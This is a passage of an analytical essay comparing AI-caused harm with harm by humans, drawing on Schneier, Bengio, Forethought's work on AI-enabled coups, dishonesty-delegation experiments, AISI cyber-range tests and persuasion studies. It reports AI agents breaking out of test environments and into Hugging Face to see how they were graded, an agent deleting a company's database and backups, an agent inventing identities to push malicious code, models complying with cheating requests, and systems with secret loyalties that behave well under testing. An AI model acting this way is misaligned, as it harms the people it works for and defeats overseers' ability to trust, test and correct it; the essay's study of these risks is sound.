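Automatic responses have worked in practice. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. According to the official report, quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused the Flash Crash* (2010), the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini, a widely traded contract on share prices, for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Some of the pressure to sell eased, more buyers became interested, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The software did not have to diagnose the problem, which no person could have done in five seconds.

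The pause worked partly because an unnecessary one would have delayed trading by only five seconds. By contrast, an automated defence that mistakenly cuts a hospital off from its own network can cause the sort of harm it was supposed to prevent. Even small errors add up. To use invented numbers again, a bank that checks ten million payments a day and wrongly blocks one in ten thousand will anger a thousand customers every day. Wiener's warning applies to automated defences as much as to attacks, since both act before anyone can check whether they are doing what their owners want.

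Detection alone isn't enough, as Knight Capital's 97 emails showed. The slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* estimate that there was between 30 seconds and a minute to respond to Slammer, and conclude that automatic defences are essential.

Schneier expected defenders to win in the long run. A company can run an AI system over its own code and fix the flaws before it sells the product, and legislators could use one to search a draft tax law for loopholes before they vote on it. He thought the transition would be dangerous, because attackers can turn the same tools on old software that nobody can fix. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) discusses customers who patch the software they use without waiting for the vendor. This would improve security, but it leaves open whether the patch is correct, whether it will work with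 everything else, and who is liable if it doesn't.

Defenders can also try to slow the machine down. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders would be able to waive the rule, and it would exclude some time-critical cases, which may well be the ones where speed is most dangerous. Five seconds is also very little time to work out that a system has made a mistake. Scharre says that a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger only the illusion of control in a self-driving car moving at highway speed in dense traffic.

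The faster-defence objection shows that the threshold can move, but not that it will always move far enough. Defenders who can automate a response that takes few resources and can be reversed have a good chance of keeping up with AI agents. If they have to ask a customer, a judge or a legislature before they act, the methods they used against human criminals may no longer work.

### A criminal with the same agents

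The formula gives 120,000 accounts whether a criminal launches the five hundred agents against the bank or the agents act on their own. Speed and scale therefore distinguish AI acting on its own from a malicious person without AI, but not from one who uses the same AI.

That assumes he lets the agents act without his approval. If he approves every theft himself and spends a minute on each, he takes 60 accounts an hour and 240 before the bank responds. That is sixty times what he could take by hand, but only a five-hundredth of what the agents could take on their own. He therefore has a strong reason to stop checking.

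Responding to the thief may still take longer because he can tell his agents to avoid setting off alarms, although agents not working for a criminal might also do that if it helped them finish a task. The harm may also become irreversible sooner, because the thief sells the pump company's records as soon as he can, whereas the analyst would delete them if someone told her what was in the folder. These differences come from what people want, not from the agents' speed or number.

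Speed can even make the two cases more alike. The analyst would have stopped her agents if she had known what they were doing, and the pump company has no such protection against a thief. If the break-in had taken thirty days, she might well have checked on the agents and stopped them. With forty minutes and two hundred agents to watch, she probably wouldn't have noticed in time.

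## Arguments from autonomy and the loss of human checks

The agents worked too fast for the analyst to stop them in time, but they broke in because they could choose their own steps, one of which was a crime. Some people who think AI risks differ in kind therefore start from autonomy. They argue that serious harm can now happen without anyone wanting it, and that a person who wants to cause it no longer needs the help of others who might have stopped him.

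### Harm that nobody asked for

Burglary requires a person willing to commit it, so police can concentrate on the fairly small number of people who might. If an AI system can do the same damage while carrying out a legitimate task, then any task it is given could be the source of that damage.

Schneier argues this in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), which he adapted from a talk at the hackers' conference DEF CON. His argument goes roughly like this:

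1. People never state a goal completely. They leave out nearly all the exceptions and limits.
2. This is mostly fine between people, because the listener knows the context and usually acts in good faith.
3. An AI system doesn't understand the context, at least not in the same way, so it may consider solutions that a person would never think of using.
4. Some of these solutions achieve the stated goal by breaking a rule or hurting somebody.

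If you ask a colleague to get you a coffee, she'll pour one from the pot or walk to the corner shop. You don't have to tell her not to buy a coffee plantation or snatch a cup from a stranger. By contrast, when a researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, it learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back.

Agents with passwords can do more damage than the vacuum cleaner could. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all its backups. Another agent, asked to book a gym class that was full, worked out how to cancel other people's reservations.

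Cases like these change where a defender has to look. If $M$ is the number of malicious tasks that people give to agents in a day, $s$ the share that succeed, $D$ the number of ordinary tasks and $q$ the share of those that end in harm anyway, the expected number of harmful events is

$$H = Ms + Dq$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI company has a million customers who each set one task a day. A hundred of them are criminals who use their task to attempt a break-in, and half succeed, which makes 50 break-ins a day. One in 100,000 of the other customers' tasks accidentally ends in a break-in, adding about 10 more. If the company finds and bans ninety of the criminals, their break-ins fall from 50 to 5, but the 10 accidental ones remain and are now the larger problem. Banning customers can't reduce those much unless the company bans nearly everybody.

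Schneier's most serious example is Volkswagen. Its engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and behave differently during them, and for years nobody found out, because it is hard to tell what software is doing. The engineers knew they were cheating, but Schneier thinks an AI system told to maximise performance and pass the test might invent the same trick without realising it was a cheat. He pointed out in *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) that programmers can forbid this trick now that they have heard of it, but there will always be others that nobody anticipated.

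The engineers' knowledge matters because anyone who knows about a fraud can refuse to take part or tell a journalist. If an AI system had written the code and nobody at Volkswagen had understood it, there would have been no secret to leak. Schneier similarly considers unintended hacks worse than intended ones because we might never know they had happened.

The AI system itself might know, however. Modern language models can explain why Volkswagen's trick was illegal. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments in July 2026, the computer scientist Ben Goertzel told CNN that the models were amoral rather than evil and "didn't know they're cheating" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). His claim is hard to verify, but Schneier's argument doesn't depend on it. Even if a system recognised the trick as illegal and used it anyway, no person at the company would know.

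Schneier repeats his earlier claim that AI hacking is "a difference in kind, not just degree". He includes hacks that a person ordered, but his point about detection separates an AI acting unasked from a person using one. When a tax adviser tells an AI system to find a loophole, at least the adviser knows that it found one, whereas an AI acting unasked might find one without anyone knowing.

None of this excuses the people who set the task. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), Schneier objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it deflects responsibility from the people who prompted the system, often the AI companies. Higgins makes the same complaint and also claims that AI can't act independently, but Schneier's argument doesn't depend on that claim.

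### When a person supplies the goal

Risks from autonomous AI can still involve a malicious person. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, gives such a person a prominent role in his May 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. The definition doesn't specify where the system's goal comes from.

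The simplest route Bengio describes begins with someone who wants to kill everybody. Such people exist, but they are rare and generally lack the means. Even a nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise, and it destroys one city or region. Bengio worries that if the method for building an AI system smarter than any human became public and the hardware became cheap, one such person could build the system and tell it in ordinary language to destroy humanity. The person wouldn't need to know how, because the system would work out the steps.

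In Bengio's story, autonomy makes a malicious person far more dangerous, but that person is still necessary. This fits Ngo's view that only the first instruction distinguishes misuse from misalignment.

Bengio also describes catastrophes that nobody intends, and he calls the circumstances behind them broader and less well understood. For example, someone might ask an AI system to fix climate change without saying clearly enough what counts as harm, and the system might design a virus to reduce the human population. He expects competition to make such accidents more likely, because companies and armies may find that more autonomous systems perform better.

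Bengio treats the malicious instruction as a separate step that may or may not happen. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he proposes polling experts on whether people will know within ten years how to build a superhuman AI system that a midsize company could afford and, if so, whether someone will intentionally instruct one to do something catastrophic. Fortune (2025) reported in October that he had warned about machines with "preservation goals" of their own, which would need no such instruction.

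The newsletter Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* describes people who use AI as a likelier cause of disaster than misaligned AI, and cites several recent hacking campaigns as evidence. That may well be right, but the relative likelihood of the two risks doesn't determine whether they differ in kind, and misaligned AI could still need its own safeguards even if it is the less likely cause.

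Bengio's proposals show that the risks from malicious people and from AI itself need partly different remedies. He recommends better mental health care, better education and less inequality to reduce the number of people who might want to destroy humanity. These would do nothing about an AI system that misunderstood a request to fix the climate. He also suggests banning powerful AI systems that have autonomy, which would help in both cases.

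### Conscience, fear and fatigue

The wrongdoer, his accomplices, and outsiders such as the victim's staff or the police can all stop a malicious act, and AI affects each of them differently.

| Check | Malicious person without AI | Malicious person with AI | AI with no malicious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscience | Can stop him at any step | Works mainly before he gives the instruction | The user would object, but only if she knew |
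| Fear of punishment | Works | Works less well if the gains grow faster than the penalty | Can only make users and companies more careful |
| Fatigue | Limits how long he tries | Largely gone | Largely gone |
| Accomplices who refuse or leak | Strong when he needs many | Weak, unless the AI refuses | Weak, unless the AI refuses |
| Outsiders | Work | Work if they notice in time | Work if they notice in time, and the user will probably help |

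A thief who spends thirty days inside a company's network could feel ashamed and stop at any point. If he sends AI agents instead, his conscience has to stop him before he launches them, because afterward he reads only a summary, which omits details that might have shamed him, such as his aunt's name. A conscientious analyst who doesn't know what her agents are doing has no chance to object.

Training could give an AI system something like a conscience. In an essay that SoylentNews reposted, Schneier writes that AIs lack a human moral compass and do what the people prompting them want. That is too strong if it means they will do anything they're asked, since developers train them to refuse some requests. Goertzel thinks the incidents of July 2026 show how important it is to instil morals in AI systems.

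Fear of punishment depends on a calculation, even if criminals do it badly. A person who cares only about money and prison goes ahead when

$$G > pF$$

where $G$ is what he expects to gain, $p$ is the chance of getting caught and $F$ is how bad he thinks the punishment would be, in money. Suppose the pump company's records would bring the thief $50,000, he has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, and he would pay a million dollars to avoid prison. (These figures are invented too.) The expected punishment is $100,000, so he stays at home. With two hundred agents he might rob twenty companies and make a million dollars. Even if his chance of getting caught triples, the expected punishment is only $300,000. Courts can give longer sentences for more victims, but he has only one life to spend in prison.

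Deterrence still works on a person who uses AI, though perhaps less well. But the analyst never weighs the risk of punishment, so a longer prison sentence wouldn't change the task she sets.

Deterrence can still affect her indirectly. If liability law made her firm or the AI company pay for the damage, both would have a reason to supervise agents more closely. But, as with the owner of the rusty tank, this only encourages people to take care.

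The threat of shutdown might deter the AI system itself if it had the self-preservation goals that worry Bengio. But such a system could avoid shutdown either by obeying the people in charge or by hiding from them, and hiding may become more attractive as the system gets better at it.

Fatigue is another check on people, and it probably prevents a lot of harm. When the pump company's website didn't provide delivery times, a human assistant would have phoned, tried again after lunch and then told the analyst that one firm hadn't replied. An agent can keep looking for another way in. According to the essay on SoylentNews, the AI researcher Simon Willison called Fable, a model from Anthropic, "relentlessly proactive". The analyst could have got some of the same benefit by limiting each agent to ten minutes, but she would have had to think of it beforehand.

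### Rulers without soldiers

Large crimes usually take more than one person, and each helper may refuse or reveal the plan. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this to people who try to seize control of a country. Even a dictator has little power if soldiers refuse to fight, officials refuse to carry out his orders and workers refuse to keep the economy running. Davidson and his colleagues call people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history.

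AI systems that could do all these jobs would let a leader replace everyone he now has to persuade. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors.

The most direct case is a workforce of AI systems loyal to a single leader. People could build one without planning a coup. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict. If the head of state later gives an illegal order, the robots may obey it, and no soldiers are left to refuse.

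An AI system's loyalty can also be secret. It might appear to serve the government while working for the chief executive of the company that made it. This would be hard to arrange today, because it would take a lot of technical work and someone would probably notice. But a chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation, which could build it into the one after that. Some of these systems might eventually run military equipment.

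A few people with much better AI than anyone else would be dangerous even if no army used AI, because they could design new weapons in private. Raising a private army has always been slow and visible because it takes so many people. If machines designed and manufactured the weapons, building a private force might be quick and secret.

All this depends on AI systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and planning, and Davidson and his colleagues acknowledge that such systems would have to be far more capable than those of April 2025. But an army wouldn't have to be fully automated, because a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep the rest of the military from intervening. Davidson and his colleagues also accept that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal by default, and they expect pressure to make military systems obey the law. The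 danger comes from leaders who have a reason to want systems that are loyal to them personally and enough authority to insist on it.

In these coups, a person seizes power with the help of AI. Davidson thinks they closely resemble an AI takeover, in which the systems seize power for themselves, and one can turn into the other. A leader might stage a successful coup with systems that only pretended to be loyal, and lose power to them later. Neither requires human soldiers, so the lack of accomplices distinguishes both from a coup by a person without AI, but not from each other.

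Needing other people's help can limit the harm an organization does even when nobody is malicious. Bengio compares misaligned AI to a corporation that pursues profit at the public's expense, for instance by polluting and paying the fine because that costs less than stopping. Such a corporation still relies on employees, though they may not see the consequences of what it does. Bengio asks readers to imagine AI systems that behave like such corporations but are smarter and don't need people to carry out their actions. There would then be no employees who might notice the harm.

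### Twenty helpers

The value of accomplices as a check depends on how many a plan needs and whether they make up their minds separately. Suppose a plan needs $n$ helpers, each refuses with probability $r$, their decisions are independent, and a single refusal stops everything. The chance that the plan gets past all of them is

$$P = (1-r)^n$$

Suppose a plan needs twenty helpers, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them agree is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent, so the plan will probably fail even though each helper is very likely to agree.

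Suppose the planner replaces them with twenty copies of one AI model. The model also refuses 10 per cent of the time, but the copies either all refuse or all comply. The plan therefore succeeds 90 per cent of the time, more than seven times as often as it did with people.

Training can reverse this. If the developer trains the model to refuse such plans 99 per cent of the time, the plan gets past all twenty copies only 1 per cent of the time, and the planner would have done better with people. A company can raise the refusal rate to prevent coups, but a would-be dictator who runs the company can lower it, so it matters a great deal who controls the training.

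A 99 per cent refusal rate is less reassuring if the planner can keep asking. If he rewords the request a hundred times, and each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, he has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. He couldn't try this with a hundred generals, because one of them would report him. If the developer monitors refusals and closes his account after the third, his chance falls to about 3 per cent.

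The same is true of people. If the plan needs only fifteen of the twenty human helpers, and any who refuse keep quiet, it succeeds about 99 per cent of the time. That is better for the planner than using the copies that refuse 10 per cent of the time. Human helpers are a strong check when any one of them can stop the plan, either by refusing to do a job nobody else can do or by telling someone about it.

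### People who obey and copies that disagree

One objection is that people often obey. If each of the twenty helpers refuses only 1 per cent of the time, all of them comply about 82 per cent of the time, and the planner gains little by replacing them with AI systems. Experiments can measure how often people and AI systems actually refuse.

Human helpers don't decide independently either. A planner picks people he expects to agree, and they watch one another. Davidson and his colleagues note that coups often succeed by creating the impression that success is inevitable, which discourages people who might have resisted. The chance that all twenty helpers in a real conspiracy go along is therefore probably higher than 12 per cent. The objection makes losing accomplices as a check less serious, especially for small crimes, since a thief who needs only two helpers risks at most two refusals.

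Another objection is that copies of a model may not decide alike. Their answers usually involve some randomness, and copies that have seen different documents may reach different conclusions. In at least one attack by a group of AI agents, one of them declined to join in. If the twenty copies decide alike half of the time and independently the other half, the chance that the plan succeeds is

$$P = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.51$$

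This is much lower than 90 per cent but still over four times the figure for independent people.

Governments can also make the copies less alike by using AI from several independent companies, as Forethought recommends for armies. If the twenty helpers run on four different models whose refusals are independent, and each model refuses 10 per cent of the time, the plan's chance of success falls from 90 to 66 per cent. If one of the four instead refuses 99 per cent of the time, the chance of success falls below 1 per cent.

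The planner can also use differences between copies, dividing the work so that each copy sees only a harmless part. Forethought warns that a model may not recognise preparations for a coup within a single session, because some of them look like ordinary lobbying or security work. Criminals also hide their plans from human helpers, but people who work together tend to tell each other what they have seen.

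### Inspection and the off switch

One great advantage of AI systems over human accomplices is that people can test them beforehand. A developer can put a model through something close to a thousand staged coups to find out whether it would join, which a defence minister can't do with every officer. If the results are bad, the developer can then change the model's training.

Forethought proposes several ways to use this advantage. Independent groups would test whether a model helps with coups in a wide range of situations, and auditors would search it for hidden objectives. Developers would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model to check later whether anyone had altered it. The model would alert outsiders if anyone asked it to help with a coup. Autonomous weapons would have an off switch that worked independently of the neural network's behaviour. If all this worked, an AI workforce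 could be a stronger check on a dictator than a human one.

The person these inspections are meant to stop may be in charge of them. A chief executive could give auditors too little access or weaker AI than his own company uses. Systems with a secret loyalty might also behave well whenever they are tested. Davidson and his colleagues reply that a leader can't remove every safeguard alone. A government, for example, can't rewrite the terms of its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement.

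Current controls on AI agents also fall short of what is possible. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, methods that already existed would have prevented this. The essay also cautions that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in control methods.

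Outsiders can sometimes stop an AI agent without knowing how it works. Britain's AI Security Institute found that in one of its tests, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Schneier (2026) recounts in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the agent invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused to approve it, and whether a criminal was behind the request made no difference to that decision.

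However, whether the off switch gets used depends on whether the person in control is a criminal. The analyst would have used it after one call from the pump company, whereas the thief would have responded to the same call by copying the database faster.

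## Experiments that compare people with AI systems

Researchers can measure how often people and AI systems refuse to help with crimes. How much a criminal gains by replacing human accomplices with AI depends on those refusal rates. Researchers can also test whether AI systems match skilled people at work a criminal needs, such as breaking into a network or winning a stranger's trust, and whether someone who has such a system can do everything the system can.

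### Lying through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied cheating with a die-roll game. Participants saw a die roll on a screen, reported the number and earned that many US cents. Nothing prevented them from reporting a six every time. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The sums are small, but cheating in this task, which researchers have used in hundreds of studies, predicts dishonesty elsewhere, such as travelling on public transport without a ticket.

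In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it. Some of those using the program told it exactly which number to report for each roll. Others trained it by choosing one of three sets of examples, in which the reports were honest, sometimes too high, or always six. The rest of the program's users set a seven-position dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

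| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| Through a program, with explicit rules | About 75% |
| Through a program, with chosen training data | About 50% |
| Through a program, with a goal dial | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, made the programs optional. About half of the people who could use one did, and they were about as honest as the people in the first experiment who had to use one.

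Köbis and colleagues think the difference comes from how much people have to admit to themselves. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the machine, without having to spell it out as they would by writing "if I roll a 1, report a 6". An analyst who tells her agents to "get the figures however you can" similarly avoids spelling out any wrongdoing. If these results carry over to ordinary work, many people may fall between the thief and the analyst who never imagined a break-in.

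The figure for the dial is less striking than it looks because only one of the seven positions counted as honest. People who set the dial at random would have been classed as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues also analysed the numbers people reported, without sorting people into honest and dishonest.

Neither experiment compared a machine with a human helper. A sales manager can also set her staff a target and not ask how they meet it, so the cause may be vague instructions rather than machines. The programs also had no way to refuse, because they only applied a rule or adjusted some numbers. The experiments do test the conscience of the people giving the instructions, which seems to restrain them much less when they don't have to say what they want.

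### Who follows a dishonest instruction

In the next study, 390 principals each wrote one instruction in ordinary language for a human agent and another for a chatbot. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would request more cheating from machines than from people, but they found no significant difference. When people had to put their request into words, they seem to have been about as reluctant to ask a machine to lie as to ask a person.

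The agents differed much more than the requests did. Another 975 people were given the instructions, and so was GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal had wanted, so refusing cost them money. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, human agents fully complied with 42 per cent of them and GPT-4 with 93 per cent, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

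People may have worded their requests to machines differently, which could explain why GPT-4 complied more often than human agents did. To check, Köbis and colleagues gave human agents the instructions meant for machines and gave GPT-4 the ones meant for people, without telling either about the swap. GPT-4 still complied and many of the people still refused, so the difference came from the agents.

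If three human helpers each complied 42 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three would go along with a plan only about 7 per cent of the time, which would make people a very strong check. But the 42 per cent figure can't be applied to real conspiracies. Compliance there could be higher, because a thief chooses his helpers, whereas the people in the experiment were strangers with a few cents at stake who could refuse without facing the person who had asked. It could also be lower, because many people who would cheat on a die roll would refuse to help with a burglary. The experiment still gives good reason to think that people refused more often than the models of the time.

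Köbis and colleagues later gave requests for full cheating to four models. GPT-4, its successor GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98 per cent of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. (GPT-4's figure differs slightly from the earlier 93 per cent because this test sampled its answers differently and used only instructions written for machines.)

They then tried to stop the cheating by adding one of three messages. The mildest said that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. Another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strictest forbade misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's request.

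GPT-4 mostly became honest whichever message it received. The three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the strict prohibition came at the end of the user's request. A user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add that prohibition, so a company would have to attach it automatically. The company would also need a separate prohibition for each kind of dishonesty, and programmers can only forbid what they have thought of, as Schneier pointed out about Volkswagen's trick.

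The last study used a tax declaration instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35 per cent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. This time principals wanted machines to declare slightly less than human agents, on average 82.9 per cent of their income compared with 85.0 per cent. The difference was small but statistically significant, and two per cent of a country's declared income would be a great deal of money.

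When the principal wanted to declare nothing at all, the agents responded as follows:

| Agent | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% | 61% |

GPT-4 was as likely as a person to declare the full amount. It carried out the whole fraud more than twice as often because the people in this study who weren't honest usually did only part of what the principal asked, which prevented some of the damage. Partial compliance helps when the harm depends on an amount, like unpaid tax, but is less useful when a helper has only one thing to do, such as unlocking a door.

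Every dishonest request in these studies came from a person who wanted to cheat. The results therefore compare a person who has to rely on human helpers with one who has AI. When principals asked for honesty, both people and GPT-4 nearly always reported honestly, so the studies found no sign of GPT-4 cheating unasked. But reporting a die roll honestly is easy, because nothing in the game obstructs an honest agent. The analyst's agents, by contrast, broke into the database only after the honest way of getting delivery times had failed.

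The four models date from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since changed how they train models to refuse, so the 98 per cent compliance rate may or may not hold for a model from late 2026. The results for people should stay accurate for longer, since people's willingness to cheat for a few cents probably changes much more slowly than AI systems do.

### Breaking into a practice network

An AI system that is willing to help the thief is of little use if it can't get into the pump company's database. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this sort of ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one of them, The Last Ones. The attacker must explore the network, steal passwords and move from one computer to another to reach a protected internal database and steal data from it.

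The whole attack has 32 steps, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

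In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in six of ten attempts. The improvement could be luck, because with so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But in three of ten attempts, the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

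These results are limited evidence about speed, because the 20 hours is an estimate and AISI plotted the models' progress against the amount of text they processed, not against time. Such estimates can be quite wrong. In a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, which it says could be too high or too low.

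The results do bear on scale, because a thief can run more copies of a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If each attempt succeeds independently, at least one of five will succeed 83 per cent of the time. This works only if the failures go unnoticed. The Last Ones had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. At a real company, the first clumsy attempt might lead someone to reset the passwords, which would ruin the other four. AISI had also already given the model access to the network, so it didn't have to gain entry by something like tricking the clerk in accounts.

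AISI answered some of these objections by building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. It had much stronger security and no planted way in. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and AI solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

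The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have been one of its faster runs. Both models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, less than the British minimum wage, so the results are good evidence that a skilled intruder's work can be done cheaply.

Fifteen hours is much longer, however, than the forty minutes in the story about the pump company, and would have given security staff most of a day to notice the attack. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software but had no security staff, so nobody knows whether staff would have noticed. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helped review the network's design, warned that the test was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

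Other features of the test helped the models. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models skip part of the intended route. But AISI thinks the models could do better with a larger budget or a person guiding them.

The clearest finding is that the models worked autonomously. AISI gave them only an objective. They formed and tested hypotheses about how the defences worked, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. A person could therefore start an attack like this without knowing how to carry it out and without approving any of the steps.

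But AISI set the aim and switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. The tests therefore show what a malicious person might achieve with AI after getting past any refusals, but they can't show how often an agent would attack a network without being told to.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh recommended familiar measures to organisations, such as disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, protecting administrators' accounts and keeping tested backups. He said that the tools to protect the country from both conventional and AI-powered attacks already exist, and that what is new is how urgently organisations need to use them. This supports the claim that defences against an attacker with AI have to improve only in degree. However, his recommendation to deal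 with weaknesses within hours, not days, may be harder to meet without a change in method. Organisations that now need a committee's approval for each repair may have to give that up.

### Persuasion at human speed

The man who robbed the pump company by hand started by writing a convincing email to a clerk. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems are better than people at changing a stranger's mind. Their four experiments had 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders.

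In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI system.

The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. Hackenburg and colleagues also held a tournament among 1,154 people to find the most persuasive, and the AI systems beat the winners by 5.6 points. The AI systems' strongest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and had the chance to win £1,000 for the best performance.

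The second experiment helps separate speed from skill. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues first brought back 43 of the debaters for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The researchers then limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about as long before replying. With those limits, the measured difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

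This is unusually direct evidence about why AI is more persuasive than a skilled person. The AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very poor at telling when a partner had made things up. On this evidence, AI beats a champion debater by supplying more material in the same time, which is a difference in degree. The experiment limited length and pace together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

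Most people who write fraudulent emails are not champion debaters, though. Even when slowed down, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached champions and roughly twice as persuasive as ordinary members of the public. A scammer who writes poorly would therefore gain skill from it as well as speed. A professional con artist might gain less than the debaters' results suggest, because he can paste in prepared text. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep the debaters from using AI.

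Hackenburg and colleagues found a difference in scale, although they hadn't set out to study it. Participants assigned to a human persuader were less often matched with a partner, because persuaders had to be logged in and all of them might be busy. An AI system can open another conversation. The researchers also checked whether fatigue made the human persuaders worse, since they often held several conversations in a row, and found no sign that it did. This is weak evidence against the idea that tiredness protects victims, at least over a few hours of typing for good pay. The experiment didn't test the effect of fatigue over something like a month of break-ins.

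The AI's advantage in changing opinions extended to raising money. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

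Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This is reassuring about elections, where an opinion has to last until polling day, but less so about fraud, where a victim only has to believe an email until they have typed their password.

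All the conversations were between strangers, in text, and about lawful causes. Participants couldn't check a request in person, whereas a clerk who gets an odd request in her manager's name can go and ask the manager. The AI systems argued for what the researchers told them to, so the study compares people with and without AI. It didn't test whether an AI would try to persuade anyone on its own initiative, or whether a human persuader would have refused to lie.

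### When the person has to do the work

People who compare an AI with a person using the same AI usually assume that the person can use everything the AI knows. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this assumption in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring small amounts of liquid, keeping human cells alive and assembling pieces of DNA.

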